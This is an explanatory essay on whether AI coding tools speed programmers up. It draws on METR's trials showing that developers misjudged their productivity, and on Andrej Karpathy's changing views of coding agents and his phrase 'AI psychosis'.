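Daily use gives people plenty of evidence about AI, but they can still misread it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial called *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

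For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' final estimate was 80 minutes with AI, but the true figure was 119. After weeks of first-hand experience, they had changed their estimate by only four percentage points, and it was still off by 39. One plausible reason is that reading and correcting a model's code feels easier than writing it, so people remember less effort and assume less time has passed.

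The trial was small, and the real slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers were working on large, mature projects they already understood, which left less for a model to contribute. They also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were old models by 2026. The result therefore doesn't show whether Codex speeds up programmers today, but it is still good evidence that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them.

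METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the results had moved towards a speed-up. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. As a result, the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

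Self-selection biases opinion surveys and METR's newer experiment in opposite directions. Surveys of AI users overrepresent enthusiasts, while METR's experiment drives them away by requiring participants to give up AI for half their tasks. METR said it would change the experiment's design because of this.

### What Karpathy meant by "AI Psychosis"

Karpathy used the phrase on the podcast No Priors in March 2026 to describe his own condition. As a doctoral student, he had worried whenever his graphics processors sat idle. 凤凰网 reports that he now worried about not using all the tokens he could. An agent can work all night, so every hour without one running felt like a waste. In April he extended the phrase to professional users, and in October he described a similar feeling as vertigo at a curve of ability that was turning vertical.

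In Karpathy's April post, the people with the most "psychosis" are also the ones who judge the technology correctly, so he didn't mean a mental illness or even a mistake. Journalists and doctors have used the same term for delusions that develop or grow worse during long conversations with a chatbot.

A programmer with Karpathy's kind of psychosis could also misjudge the value of the work, as the METR developers misjudged their time. In *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, Jiralerspong (2026) admits to having been a "slopaholic", someone who overuses AI agents. A cartoon graph in the essay shows programmers becoming more productive as they rely more on AI, up to a summit called Karpathy Peak, after which productivity drops down Slop Cliff. At the bottom, beside a Pit of Psychosis, a figure labelled "ME" sits at a laptop and dreams of wearing a crown on the summit.

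The essay is one person's story, told partly as a joke, but the dreaming figure makes a serious point. Someone who has gone too far may feel exactly like someone at the peak, since both are producing more code than ever, and token counts can't distinguish between them. The spending figures have the same weakness, because a subscriber who pays $903 a month may be getting a lot done or generating software that nobody needs.

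### How Karpathy changed his own mind

In October 2025 Karpathy was a prominent sceptic about agents. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the so-called year of agents was more likely to take a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent as something like an employee or intern one might hire. Karpathy's evidence came from his own programming. Coding models had been little help with nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot, because its code was unusual. He said they kept misunderstanding it because they remembered too many typical ways of doing things from the internet. Willison quotes him as saying that "the models have so many cognitive deficits".

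Some listeners took this as a gloomy forecast. According to Fortune, Karpathy replied on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. Elon Musk, for example, was predicting at the time that AGI would arrive that year or the next.

Karpathy had complained that models lack continual learning, meaning they don't keep what they learn on the job. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) doubted that this was a separate ability. Models recall their training text only hazily, but they answer much more precisely about a document placed in the context window, as do people with the document in front of them. If good notes can replace much of what memory does, an agent may become useful without a new way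 of learning.

On 26 December, two months after the podcast, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and that the profession was being "dramatically refactored". He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the available tools properly, and wrote that failing to do so felt "decidedly like a skill issue", slang for a problem that is the user's own fault. Futurum Group's *Karpathy's Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* quotes the post.

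One programmer drew the opposite conclusion from the same complaint. The programmer argued that if even Karpathy couldn't keep up with the agents, memory systems and other tools needed to get good results, then models still couldn't solve complex tasks from simple instructions, and telling people they were using them wrongly only confirmed it. This objection was reasonable in December 2025, and it identifies a weakness in the "skill issue" explanation, which people can use to excuse any failure by blaming the user. By October 2026, however, Karpathy was describing whole projects done from a single instruction, so at least for him the tools had become much less of an obstacle.

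Karpathy's change of mind is smaller than it looks in 凤凰网's account, which describes him going from sceptic to convert within a year. A model can take over most of a programmer's typing and still fall short of the employee he described on the podcast, and his December post did not withdraw his ten-year estimate for AGI. But he did reverse his view of coding agents by trying newer ones on the work he knew best. He had the money, skill and professional interest to keep trying, while someone who gave up on a free chatbot in 2025 had less reason to.

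On 9 June 2026, Willison quoted Karpathy telling people that they could ask Claude Fable 5 for anything, from dashboards to apps they would use only once. Karpathy had then been working for Anthropic, which makes the model, for three weeks. His employer therefore benefits when people believe his praise in June and his claims about the insiders in October. But the job can't explain why he changed his mind, because he had handed most of his coding to agents five months before he took it.
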